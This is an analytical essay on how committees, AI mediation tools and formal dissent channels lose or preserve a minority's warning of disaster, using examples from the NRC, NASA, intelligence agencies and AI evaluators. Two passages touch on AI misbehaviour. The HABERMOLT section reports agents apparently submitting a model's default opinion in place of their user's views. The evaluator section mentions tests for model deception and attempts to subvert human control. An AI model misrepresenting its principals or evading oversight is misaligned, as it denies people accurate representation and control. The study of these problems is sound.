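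This is evidence against the claim that seeking agreement buries minority views. In a group of five, a minority is one or two people, and their critiques changed the text more than their numbers alone would justify. Members also preferred the revised statement to the first one about two-thirds of the time. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions written with the critiques above revisions written without them, so the minority's influence did not make the statement less popular. Privacy may have helped, because a lone doubter could write a critique without facing four people who disagreed.

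The measurement is limited when the minority view is a warning, because it records which side a text leans towards but not the reasons. If four members support a new dam and one says that the rock beneath it is cracked, a revised statement might support the dam "with appropriate caution" or might report the cracks. Both would sit closer to the dissenter's side, but an engineer would know where to look only from the second. Most of the questions also concerned policy and values, such as immigration or the minimum wage, where a compromise between two positions makes sense, unlike on a factual question such as whether the rock is cracked.

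The system does not check facts either, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. A correct warning has the same chance of entering the group statement as a mistaken one from an equally eloquent member.

Members' opinions also drifted towards the majority. The majority gained supporters in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. In the first of three main samples, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. When a further 372 people only read and rated one another's opinions, their groups did not converge, so mediation seems to have caused the shift. Some people may have learned something and changed their minds for good reasons. But if an organisation keeps only the statement, it will not know that some members had doubts before mediation. Keeping the original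 opinions alongside the statement would solve this with little effort, since the software already has them.

### Objections to optimising for agreement

Chooi and colleagues criticise the Habermas Machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, because a draft that a majority prefers to every other draft always wins, however much the minority dislikes it. The minority's extra weight is an average over many groups, and they want a guarantee for each group.

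One proposal is a proportional veto, which lets a coalition block a statement if its members all prefer a large enough share of the possible statements to it. The required share falls as the coalition grows. For example, 30 per cent of the group can block a statement if they agree that a set containing more than 70 per cent of the possible statements is better. Suppose a language model writes a neutral summary 99 times in 100 and insults a minority once. Under the Schulze method, a bare majority can choose the insult if voters find the neutral versions interchangeable, but the proportional veto lets even a small minority block it.

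The protection is weaker for a lone warning. One member in a panel of twelve is 8.3 per cent of the group and can block a statement only if they prefer more than 91.7 per cent of the alternatives to it. With 100 equally likely drafts, that member can block the eight they like least. If 80 drafts omit the warning, the other members can still choose from 72 of those. If only eight omit it, the dissenter can block them all. The dissenter's power therefore depends on what the language model tends to write, and Chooi and colleagues stress that organisers must choose that source of drafts carefully.

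A group could also judge each draft by the lowest score any member gives it. The system's designers explored this option in an earlier version. Suppose five members score one draft 9, 9, 9, 9 and 2, and another 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. The first has the higher average, 7.6 against 6.8, but the second wins because its lowest score is higher. This rule would help a lone warner a great deal, but it would give equal power to a lone optimist who scores every draft with a warning at 1, and to anyone who exaggerates.

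Other critics object to agreement as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several of them. Volpe (2025) argues that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, so a system that maximises endorsement is based on a misreading of the theory it is named after. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández also argues, with Oleart, that such tools take the politics out of political disputes. These objections concern legitimacy and would hold even if every statement were accurate. They matter for warnings because a member whose objection has been left out of the statement needs a way to find out why and to contest the omission.

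Zaghouani's own proposal would subtract points from a draft for each important critique it leaves out. The penalty for one critique is

importance × (1 − s),

where s is the similarity between the critique and the closest clause in the draft. Suppose one draft has an endorsement of 0.9 but barely touches on a warning (s = 0.2), while another has an endorsement of 0.8 and states it (s = 0.9). If the warning's importance is 1 and the drafts are otherwise equal, the second wins as soon as the penalty counts for more than a seventh as much as endorsement. Somebody still has to flag the warning as important. Similarity is also a crude test, because "the valve may leak" and "the valve will not leak" use nearly the same words. The proposal is a blueprint, and its value for warnings is still to be tested.

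In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who designed the Habermas Machine, warn that maximising endorsement in very large groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance". A statement that a thousand people can endorse is unlikely to include one person's evidence. The designers suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds.

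A warning known to one person would have to survive all three rounds. Even if each round gave it a quarter more than its proportional weight, roughly as the critiques did in the 2024 experiments, it would have about 0.2 per cent of the weight in the final statement. But this design lets people read the statements from every level, so an investigator could find the table where the warning appeared and the round in which it dropped out, which a single summary of 1,000 opinions would not allow.

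Ordinary AI summaries may treat minority views worse than the Habermas Machine did. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, support using AI in public deliberation, but cite research showing that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints. In the 2024 study, the researchers used models they had trained for mediation and let members object to the first draft. An organiser who pastes a thousand comments into a general chatbot and asks for the main themes has neither safeguard.

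### What OpenAI did with disagreement

In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team, Collective Dialogues, met the same conflict in every session. A small group felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and majority voting produced rules that this group strongly opposed. This minority objected to restrictions, so the minority in a debate about AI is not always the more cautious side.

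The teams handled such minorities in different ways. Collective Dialogues looked for rules with support across political parties, and every guideline it produced with American participants had over 72 per cent support among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Another team, Generative Social Choice, published a few statements that together covered the range of opinion. Under that approach, a warning with enough supporters could appear as its own statement without having to be acceptable to everyone.

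A third team, Inclusive.AI, gave people voting tokens to spread over the statements to show how strongly they felt. In a panel of twelve with 100 tokens each, a dissenter could put all of theirs on one warning while the other eleven members spread theirs evenly over twenty other statements. The warning would receive 100 tokens and each of the others 55, so it would top the list with one supporter. Token voting can thus keep a sound warning visible despite a large majority, but it would also promote a warning from a member who was obsessed with it and had no evidence.

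Recruitment can also bias the results. Some of the teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than others, so a process that draws on them will start with fewer worried people.

Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, interviewed some of the teams and concluded that the projects shared largely unspoken assumptions. They encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry. This matters for warnings about the industry itself, because if a company picks the question, a participant who thinks it should not be building the system at all may have nowhere to say so, as happened to the person who opposed dabbling in AI.

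OpenAI later compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with the document. OpenAI used their disagreements to identify possible faults in the text and adopted changes as a result. However, this kind of comparison works best for objections that many people share, because a danger noticed by only one respondent will hardly alter the level of agreement.

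A later dataset kept individual objections in more detail. On its Alignment Blog, OpenAI describes how participants rated criteria for a good response to prompts from the same study. A positive rating meant that the model should do what the criterion described, and a negative one that it should avoid it, with a strength from 0 to 10. Participants could also write their own criteria, but only the person who wrote a criterion saw and rated it.

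Suppose one participant writes that a model must never explain a particular laboratory technique, and gives this the maximum strength. The data preserve the warning and its strength, and averaging cannot remove them. But the other participants had no chance to support the warning, correct it or explain why it was mistaken. A developer who reads the entry cannot tell whether anyone else had the same worry but didn't think to write it down. Polis would have shown the statement to other participants to find out, at the risk of a score near zero.

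### When AI agents deliberate

Some researchers have had AI models deliberate with one another, without people. Zaghouani reports that DeliberationBench, a test by Kaushal and Singh (2025), compared several forms of deliberation between language models against a simpler method that collects several answers and selects the best. The simpler method outperformed the best form of deliberation by a factor of six and cost less.

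The discussion may often have lost a good answer that was there at the start, as when a committee talks its one correct member out of the right choice. But selecting the best answer also has the advantage of a judge who can recognise a good one, which the deliberating models may have lacked. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to count how often a group begins with one correct answer and ends with a wrong one. A version of the hidden-profile task, with each fact given to a single agent, would show whether AI groups also neglect unshared information.

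In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) found signs of an earlier loss, before any discussion begins. On their public website, an AI agent interviews each user, keeps notes on their views, and joins debates on their behalf. Each agent writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the other proposals. The site then uses the Schulze method to pick the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

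Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. Average similarity within a debate was 0.745 with notes alone and 0.649 with an interview, on a scale where identical texts score 1. In the most extreme case, 36 of a debate's 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make the opinions less alike, and agents run on outside systems produced equally similar opinions. Low and colleagues think a model's usual view of a topic may be replacing the agent's information about its user.

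If so, an engineer could tell an agent about a cracked foundation, and the agent could submit the standard opinion on building safety instead, so the group would never hear the warning. The evidence is only suggestive. The comparison included just 33 opinions from fresh interviews, similar wording can hide different views, and the researchers did not test whether any particular fact went missing.

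The site gives late proposals some protection. When an agent adds one, the software places it in the middle of every existing ranking, so a late warning does not start at the bottom, and agents can move it up or down afterwards. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly e-mail shows them the action that another AI model rates as most likely to misrepresent them. An engineer who reads that e-mail could put the cracked foundation back into the debate if the model had picked the right opinion to show.

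## Procedures that draw out dissent, record it and require an answer

The weekly e-mail that lets HABERMOLT users correct their AI agents guards against only one way of losing a warning. Other organisations have devised procedures for each of the five stages, from written estimates before a meeting to formal dissents after a decision. Most of these procedures cover only one or two stages, so a group that relies on a single procedure can still lose a warning at a later stage.

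### Writing before talking

The easiest way to keep members from staying silent is to have each of them write down a probability, and the reason for it, before anyone speaks. A worried member can't mistake a colleague's confidence for evidence, because no one has expressed an opinion yet. The chair then shows everyone all the answers. The FDA's committees split more often after it switched to simultaneous voting, which suggests that answering independently matters outside the laboratory too.

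Private answers have to be collected before members learn one another's views. Crutchfield's participants answered anonymously and still conformed, because they had already seen what the others thought. A written estimate, like a deliberative poll with fixed options, also misses any danger the chair has not asked about.

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, repeats the private estimates over several rounds.

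1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and the organiser keeps the names secret.
2. The organiser circulates a summary of the answers. In many versions, experts whose answers are far from the middle also explain them, and the organiser circulates the explanations.
3. Everyone answers again.
4. The organiser stops when the answers settle down, and usually reports the median.

In an early trial of Delphi, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check the result, so the trial showed that the method produces agreement but not that the agreement was correct.

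Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed later studies that used questions with known answers. Delphi was more accurate than an average of separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two. It was more accurate than ordinary discussion in five studies and less accurate in one. Few of the questions involved anything like a rare disaster.

In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright found that people changed their forecasts less often after reading others' reasons than after seeing only a summary of the numbers, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. In the panel of twelve, the dissenter learns from the median only that the others disagree. If the organiser also circulates the dissenter's reasons, the other eleven learn about the test results behind the high estimate.

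A lone high estimate still has little or no effect on the final median. Many Delphi organisers also set a threshold for consensus, typically 75 per cent agreement (Diamond and colleagues, 2014), which a warning that persuades three people in twelve will not reach.

### Assuming that the project has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein described a quicker exercise, the premortem, in *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. A team about to start a project imagines that the project has already failed badly. Each member spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure. Members then take turns reading out one reason each until the leader has listed them all, and the team looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

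This suits tail risks because nobody has to predict a disaster. A member who has seen a warning sign but still thinks failure is unlikely can describe the sign when asked how the project failed. The leader has also asked for bad news, so reporting it looks less disloyal.

The evidence for premortems is thin. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had students assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem reduced their confidence in it more than ordinary criticism did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan was worse than the students had thought. Klein cites a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington as evidence that imagining a completed event makes people 30 per cent better at identifying the correct reasons for it, but the experiment compared the number and kind of reasons people gave and did not test whether they were correct.

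A premortem can also bury a warning in a long list. Twelve people with six reasons each may produce 72 causes of failure, and one based on a test result looks just like the guesses. If the team then votes on which causes to discuss, a danger that only one person knows about will probably finish near the bottom. The leader can reduce this problem by asking for the evidence behind each cause before anyone ranks them.

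### Assigned critics and sincere ones

A group can assign one member to be the devil's advocate, who looks for weak assumptions and missing facts in the preferred plan and presents the case against it. The group then has to defend the plan or change it. Janis recommended this to protect against groupthink.

Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions after a devil's advocate had criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. But critics who are playing a part have less effect than sincere ones. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whose assigned position matched the advocate's known opinion. Groups with the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. In a related experiment that year,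 Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

A likely explanation is that colleagues know an assigned critic disagrees because the chair asked for it, whereas they are more likely to wonder why a sincere dissenter keeps objecting at some personal risk. The assigned critic may also argue against the wrong part of the plan. Someone told to criticize a bridge design, for example, may not know about the faulty steel that a colleague is keeping quiet about. A chair should therefore look for members who really disagree and appoint a critic only if nobody does, which is still better than having no critic.

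An AI system can raise objections without risking anyone's standing. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 96 people in 24 online groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", assigned at random. Each group completed two tasks, choosing a candidate for promotion and choosing a contractor, and had an AI system for only one of them. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the bold one, and the seniors decided whether the junior deserved a bonus.

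In some groups, the AI posted a question challenging the majority's view after every eight messages. In the others it did this too, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors could not tell which posts came from the junior. The table below gives the juniors' average scores, with the first two rows on scales from 1 to 7.

| Juniors | No AI | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI also passes on the junior's dissent |
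|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of safety in speaking up | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling of being marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's own counterarguments raised juniors' satisfaction with the decision by an estimated 1.2 points. Passing on the junior's dissent lowered satisfaction by 0.6 points and made juniors feel less safe. These juniors typed more but sent no more messages than before, and the increase in typing was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

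Interviews suggest why anonymity backfired. One senior told the researchers, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The juniors watched colleagues ignore their opinions and could not step in without revealing that the opinions were theirs. Disguising an engineer's warning in this way would also hide useful information, because colleagues would not know that it came from the person who ran the test and could not ask that person questions.

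The experiment is limited as evidence about warnings because only about a dozen juniors used each version, and they were arguing for the riskier choice. The tasks also had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could measure how members felt about the decision but not whether dissent improved it. About 80 per cent of the groups' decisions matched the seniors' preference.

### Printing the disagreement

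A warning that the group has discussed may still lose the vote. Requiring only a few votes to raise the alarm gives it a better chance but also produces more false alarms. If the group goes ahead anyway, it can at least publish the vote count and the range of estimates. This takes almost no effort, and a minister who reads that the vote was eleven to one knows that somebody objected. In a minority report, the dissenters can also explain their reasons.

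In *Minority Reports*, the philosopher Haixin Dang (2023) argues that scientists who cannot agree should publish a majority report and a minority report together. A text that everyone can sign tends to contain only the little they agree on, while a majority report alone hides the evidence against its conclusions. Dang compares this with the US Supreme Court, whose dissenting opinions let readers see where the majority's reasoning is open to challenge. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote that a strong dissent also led the justice writing for the majority to refine the opinion, so a minority report may improve the main report before publication.

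Dang's main scientific example is the Many Smiles Collaboration, in which 21 laboratories tested whether facial expressions affect emotions. The project deliberately included believers and sceptics, and agreed in advance to publish any serious dissent as a supplement. No supplement was needed, because the main paper could describe the remaining disagreements. The organisers reported that the promise had made collaborators more confident that they would get credit for their work even if they disagreed with the result.

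Critics fear that groups would constantly produce minority reports, but Dang replies that this has not happened. Between 1977 and 2013, panels convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced more than 160 reports on disputed medical questions and only three minority reports. A rate below 2 per cent is also a reason to doubt that the option to dissent had much effect. When FDA advisers voted simultaneously, about three-quarters of the votes were not unanimous. The comparison is rough, because the NIH panels answered different questions and could reword a sentence until everyone accepted it, but it suggests that the right to dissent in print rarely overcomes the pressure to agree.

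A more serious objection is that companies or campaigners can use a published dissent to manufacture doubt. The tobacco industry promoted scientific disagreement about smoking to delay regulation. Dang cites evidence that even modest dissent among scientists reduces public support for environmental policy. In these cases the minority was denying a danger, so a rule that protects a lone engineer who has found a crack would also protect a consultant whom the owner pays to deny it.

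Suppose each of twelve panel members has a 5 per cent chance of being in the pay of an interested company. There is then a 46 per cent chance that at least one of them is. If any single member can publish a minority report, the company will often get one, so readers can infer little from the existence of a dissent. Requiring three signatures cuts the chance that paid members could publish a report on their own to about 2 per cent, but it also stops an honest engineer who is alone in dissenting from publishing one.

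Dang's answer is that both reports should carry their authors' names for transparency, and that minority reports may not suit a field that special interests have already captured. Names let readers check who paid whom, but they also expose an honest dissenter to retaliation, which matters more in a company than in an international panel. Printing the majority's reply next to the dissent would be a further safeguard, because readers could then see whether the majority had tested the engineer's crack and whether the consultant had any evidence. South Australia's jury attached its three minority reports without a reply from the majority.

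### Rough consensus and its weak point

The IETF, an internet standards body, makes answering objections part of its decision rule. In RFC 7282, a guide to rough consensus, Resnick writes that a working group must address every objection but need not accommodate it. For example, if a participant warns that a protocol will congest the network and tests show no congestion, the group can explain this and go ahead.

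Resnick argues that, by the same rule, five people in favour and a hundred against might still amount to rough consensus if the hundred have no technical objection that the five haven't answered. A company therefore gains little by sending employees to fill the room. Working groups often hum to show how they feel about a proposal, but Resnick treats the hum as a way to find out what remains to discuss, not as a vote.

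The procedure's weak point is that the chair decides whether an objection has been answered. In 2025 the working group for TLS, which encrypts web traffic, considered a draft that would protect connections with a new method designed to resist quantum computers, without an older method as a backup. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein warned that anyone who found a flaw in the new method could then read the traffic. He also complained that the chairs had declared consensus without resolving several objections. Participants can appeal to higher bodies in the IETF, but someone there has to make the same judgement about what counts as an answer.

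No controlled study has compared rough consensus with voting. Groups that use rough consensus can test many technical claims on a computer within days, but a panel cannot test whether a dam will survive the worst flood in a thousand years. An adequate answer to a warning about the dam might be a calculation, or an admission that nobody knows, with precautions that reflect that uncertainty.

### The nuclear regulator's differing opinions

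Employees whose managers have already decided need another way to object. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, gives its staff two. They can file a "non-concurrence" against a document still under review, or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has adopted. The NRC's directive (2023) sets out the process for differing professional opinions.

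1. The employee first tries to settle the matter with a supervisor, then files a form.
2. A senior manager sets up a review panel of staff who know the subject, in consultation with the employee.
3. The panel reports its conclusions, and the manager gives the employee a decision with reasons.
4. The manager assigns any follow-up work and sets dates for finishing it.
5. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

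The 2023 directive prohibits reprisals. It allowed 135 business days for the decision and 77 for an appeal, about ten months in total. A plant may run throughout that time on the assumption that the employee is wrong.

Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC cut these times in March 2026. The agency now aims to finish a differing opinion in 11 to 21 business days, and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15 instead of the usual 59. Two trials of the faster non-concurrence process averaged 7.5 days. Reviewers now work on a case full-time, and the agency first checks whether it has already dealt with the same issue. Congress had asked that each dissent's effect on schedules be in proportion to its safety significance. Staff use the two routes about ten times a year or fewer, out of thousands of decisions.

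A faster answer helps a warning if it arrives before the decision takes effect. But the new screening tool could harm warnings about rare disasters, because it ranks each dissent by safety significance to decide how much effort it gets, and the two sides often disagree about that significance. Suppose an accident would cost $10 billion. A manager who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 sees an expected loss of $100,000, while an engineer who puts it at 1 in 100 sees $100 million. If the screening uses the manager's figure, the engineer's warning gets a brief review because the manager already thinks it is wrong. Using the dissenter's estimate, after checking that it has some basis, would avoid this.

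Fear of reprisal may discourage people from filing dissents. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a 2013 survey of staff who had filed non-concurrences. Seventy-five per cent reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63 per cent felt excluded from work, and 25 per cent thought they had missed a promotion. Only 32 per cent felt that the agency had fully considered their views.

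These percentages probably come from very few people. The first three are exactly what six, five and two out of eight respondents would give, but 32 per cent of eight is not a whole number. The figures on reprisals may therefore describe only the respondents who had reported some harm. The agency's inspector general substantiated several complaints about performance reviews, so the problem was real, though its size is uncertain.

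Surveys of the whole staff are more reliable, with response rates of nearly 80 per cent. Lochbaum (2018) quotes results from 2015 in *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. Sixty-eight per cent of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 20 per cent had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view. If about a third of the staff did not say they felt safe, ten filings a year are poor evidence that only ten people had serious objections.

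### NASA and the State Department

After losing the shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its staff a formal dissent process. A team member may agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a higher manager to review it. In the last case, the dissenter and the decision maker write down the facts they agree on, then their separate positions and reasons, and present the document together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal, level by level, up to the Administrator, who heads the agency.

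Writing the document together should prevent a repeat of Challenger, when senior managers heard of Thiokol's agreement but not the argument behind it. In June 2006, by contrast, NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard the case against launching the shuttle Discovery before he decided to launch. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, had recommended waiting until engineers redesigned parts of the fuel tank's foam. Griffin reasoned that the danger was mainly to the shuttle, because if foam damaged it, the crew could shelter on the space station. Scolese and O'Connor put their objections on record and accepted the decision, and Discovery came home safely.

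That flight is little evidence of whether Griffin judged the risk correctly, but he made the decision knowing about the warning and gave a reason for overruling it. The case was also an easy test of the process, since both dissenters held senior posts. Rodney Rocha, who did not send managers his strongest e-mail about Columbia, would still have had to decide to start the process. A worried junior engineer may prefer the option to disagree but support the decision, which triggers no review.

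Since 1971, the State Department's Dissent Channel has let diplomats send objections past their superiors. Every message goes to the Secretary of State through the Policy Planning Staff, according to Dorman's *Recognizing Achievement, Looking Ahead*. Department rules have called for a substantive reply, normally within 30 to 60 working days. A rule that the State Department (2026) revised in January exempts views employees send through the internal channel from the clearance required for public statements.

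The Foreign Service Journal (2023) gives an average of almost nine messages a year and a record of 33 in 1977. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, written during the Reagan administration, counts 28 for 1977 and only five for the year before it appeared. By its account, the Carter administration had encouraged use of the channel, while many officers under Reagan said they were afraid to use it. The steep fall suggests that the number of messages partly reflects how safe people feel, though diplomats may also have had more to object to in some years than in others.

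Fear of voicing dissent appears to be a problem again. AlterNet, summarising a Politico report, describes "a pervasive sense of fear" at many diplomatic posts about expressing even basic disagreement. Both reports rely on unnamed officials, so we cannot tell from them how widespread the fear is.

The channel can carry a warning of disaster quickly. In July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later told senators, "I factored what I read and heard into my thinking and into my actions," according to The Foreign Service Journal. Kabul fell in August, about a month after the message, while the limit of 60 working days for a reply would have run until October.

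Other messages have opposed decisions that the leadership had no intention of changing. In 2025, diplomats and aid workers sent a message objecting to the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, arguing that it would endanger American staff and worsen humanitarian crises. USAID still closed in July 2025. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits the message with prompting congressional inquiries and closer scrutiny, but the journal belongs to the diplomats' own association, which honours dissenters.

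### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Employees can miss out on promotions for dissenting. Outside evaluators have a different weakness, since the company controls what they see. In late 2026 two AI developers gave outsiders some right to publish their findings.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, would get access similar to an employee's and would publish their risk assessments. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic cannot veto these assessments but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for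 their trade secrets.

The first test came within weeks, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

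This keeps a warning in the report but makes it harder for anyone else to check. Readers must trust METR's judgement, much as a panel must trust an engineer who cannot show them the test results. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Disclosing the redactions is still valuable, because otherwise a reader could assume that a thin argument reflected all the evidence.

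OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The terms, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, let them publish independently but allow the company to redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six of its staff would look for signs that models try to subvert human control. Apollo also obtained the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly.

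That last right soon became important. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo complained in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite finding. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without comparing the agreed scope with the access Apollo received. Under a confidential agreement, though, they would not even know that a reassuring report from this project might rest on a narrow examination.

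Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it as a voluntary step with credible partners. Neither company's arrangement requires it to act on a finding or to answer one in public by a set date, as the NRC must answer its own staff. A company can also decline to renew access, which gives evaluators who hope to return a reason to soften their warnings.

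### Recorded and ignored

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies produced a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes for Congress, which was about to vote on authorising a war. Most of the agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed and had its dissent printed in the estimate. The bureau found the evidence inadequate, doubted that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, and called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Investigators concluded after the invasion that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991.

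The estimate did much of what advocates of minority reports recommend. It named the dissenting bureau, gave reasons and placed the main objection with the key judgements. But the objection to the uranium reports appeared only in an annex. The public version that most people used, released three days after the classified one, omitted the bureau's dissent on the nuclear programme and reduced the dispute over the tubes to "some believe". Few members of Congress read the full classified text, and a White House official later said that President Bush had not read all of it either.

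Unlike most dissenters in this field, the bureau warned that its colleagues had exaggerated a danger. It also wrongly accepted that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A policymaker in 2002 could not have told from the bureau's record alone which of its judgements to trust. The dissent deserved an answer on points of evidence, such as whether the tubes suited ordinary rockets, but the Bush administration decided to go to war without one.

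After dismissing signs of the Egyptian and Syrian attack in 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Its staff can send papers directly to senior commanders and political leaders. According to Israeli press reports, in the weeks before 7 October 2023 the unit circulated several papers that questioned the belief that Hamas did not want a war. The papers do not appear to have predicted an invasion as large as the one that followed, in which Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people.

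When a permanent devil's advocate is right, its warning is hard to distinguish from its routine objections. Suppose the unit objects to 95 per cent of mistaken assessments and 90 per cent of correct ones. If commanders think an assessment has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, an objection from the unit should raise that to only 2.1 per cent. They would be right to give little weight to the mere fact that the unit disagreed, but they should still consider any new evidence in its paper.

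A sincere dissenter with specific evidence fared no better. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that Hamas had rehearsed an attack closely resembling a plan that Israel had obtained more than a year before. A colonel praised the analysis but dismissed the scenario as imaginary, according to e-mails that *The New York Times* described. Officers could have checked the analyst's claim against the plan and the exercise. No rule required the colonel to show why the similarity was harmless, or to pass the disagreement upwards if the analyst was not satisfied. NASA's process would have let the analyst demand both.

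### Comparing the procedures

The ratings of evidence below refer to warnings about rare disasters, for which even the better-studied procedures have mostly indirect support.

| Procedure | Stage of loss it addresses | Strength of evidence | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates before discussion | Unspoken | Moderate: laboratory studies and the FDA's voting change | A few minutes; covers only the question asked |
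| Delphi rounds with reasons | Unspoken; not discussed | Moderate for ordinary estimates, weak for rare disasters | Days or weeks; the median can hide the warning |
| Premortem | Unspoken | Weak: lowers confidence, with no proof of better decisions | About an hour; long lists of unranked causes |
| Assigned devil's advocate | Not discussed | Moderate in laboratories, but sincere dissent works better | One member's time; easy to discount |
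| AI-generated counterarguments | Not discussed | Weak: one small experiment, which measured satisfaction | Cheap; people may ignore them |
| Low alarm quota | Outvoted | Strong in theory, little tested in practice | More false alarms |
| Vote counts and ranges of estimates | Averaged away; left out of the report | Weak: mainly argument and examples | Almost free; gives no reasons |
| Minority report | Left out of the report | Weak: rarely used even where allowed | Interested parties can exploit it |
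| Rough consensus | Not discussed; outvoted | Weak: long practice, no controlled comparison | Slow; relies on the chair's judgement |
| Formal dissent with a written answer | Recorded but not acted on | Weak: case histories and staff surveys | Staff time; risk to the dissenter's career |
| Publication rights for outside evaluators | Left out of the report | Too new to judge | Redactions; the company controls access |
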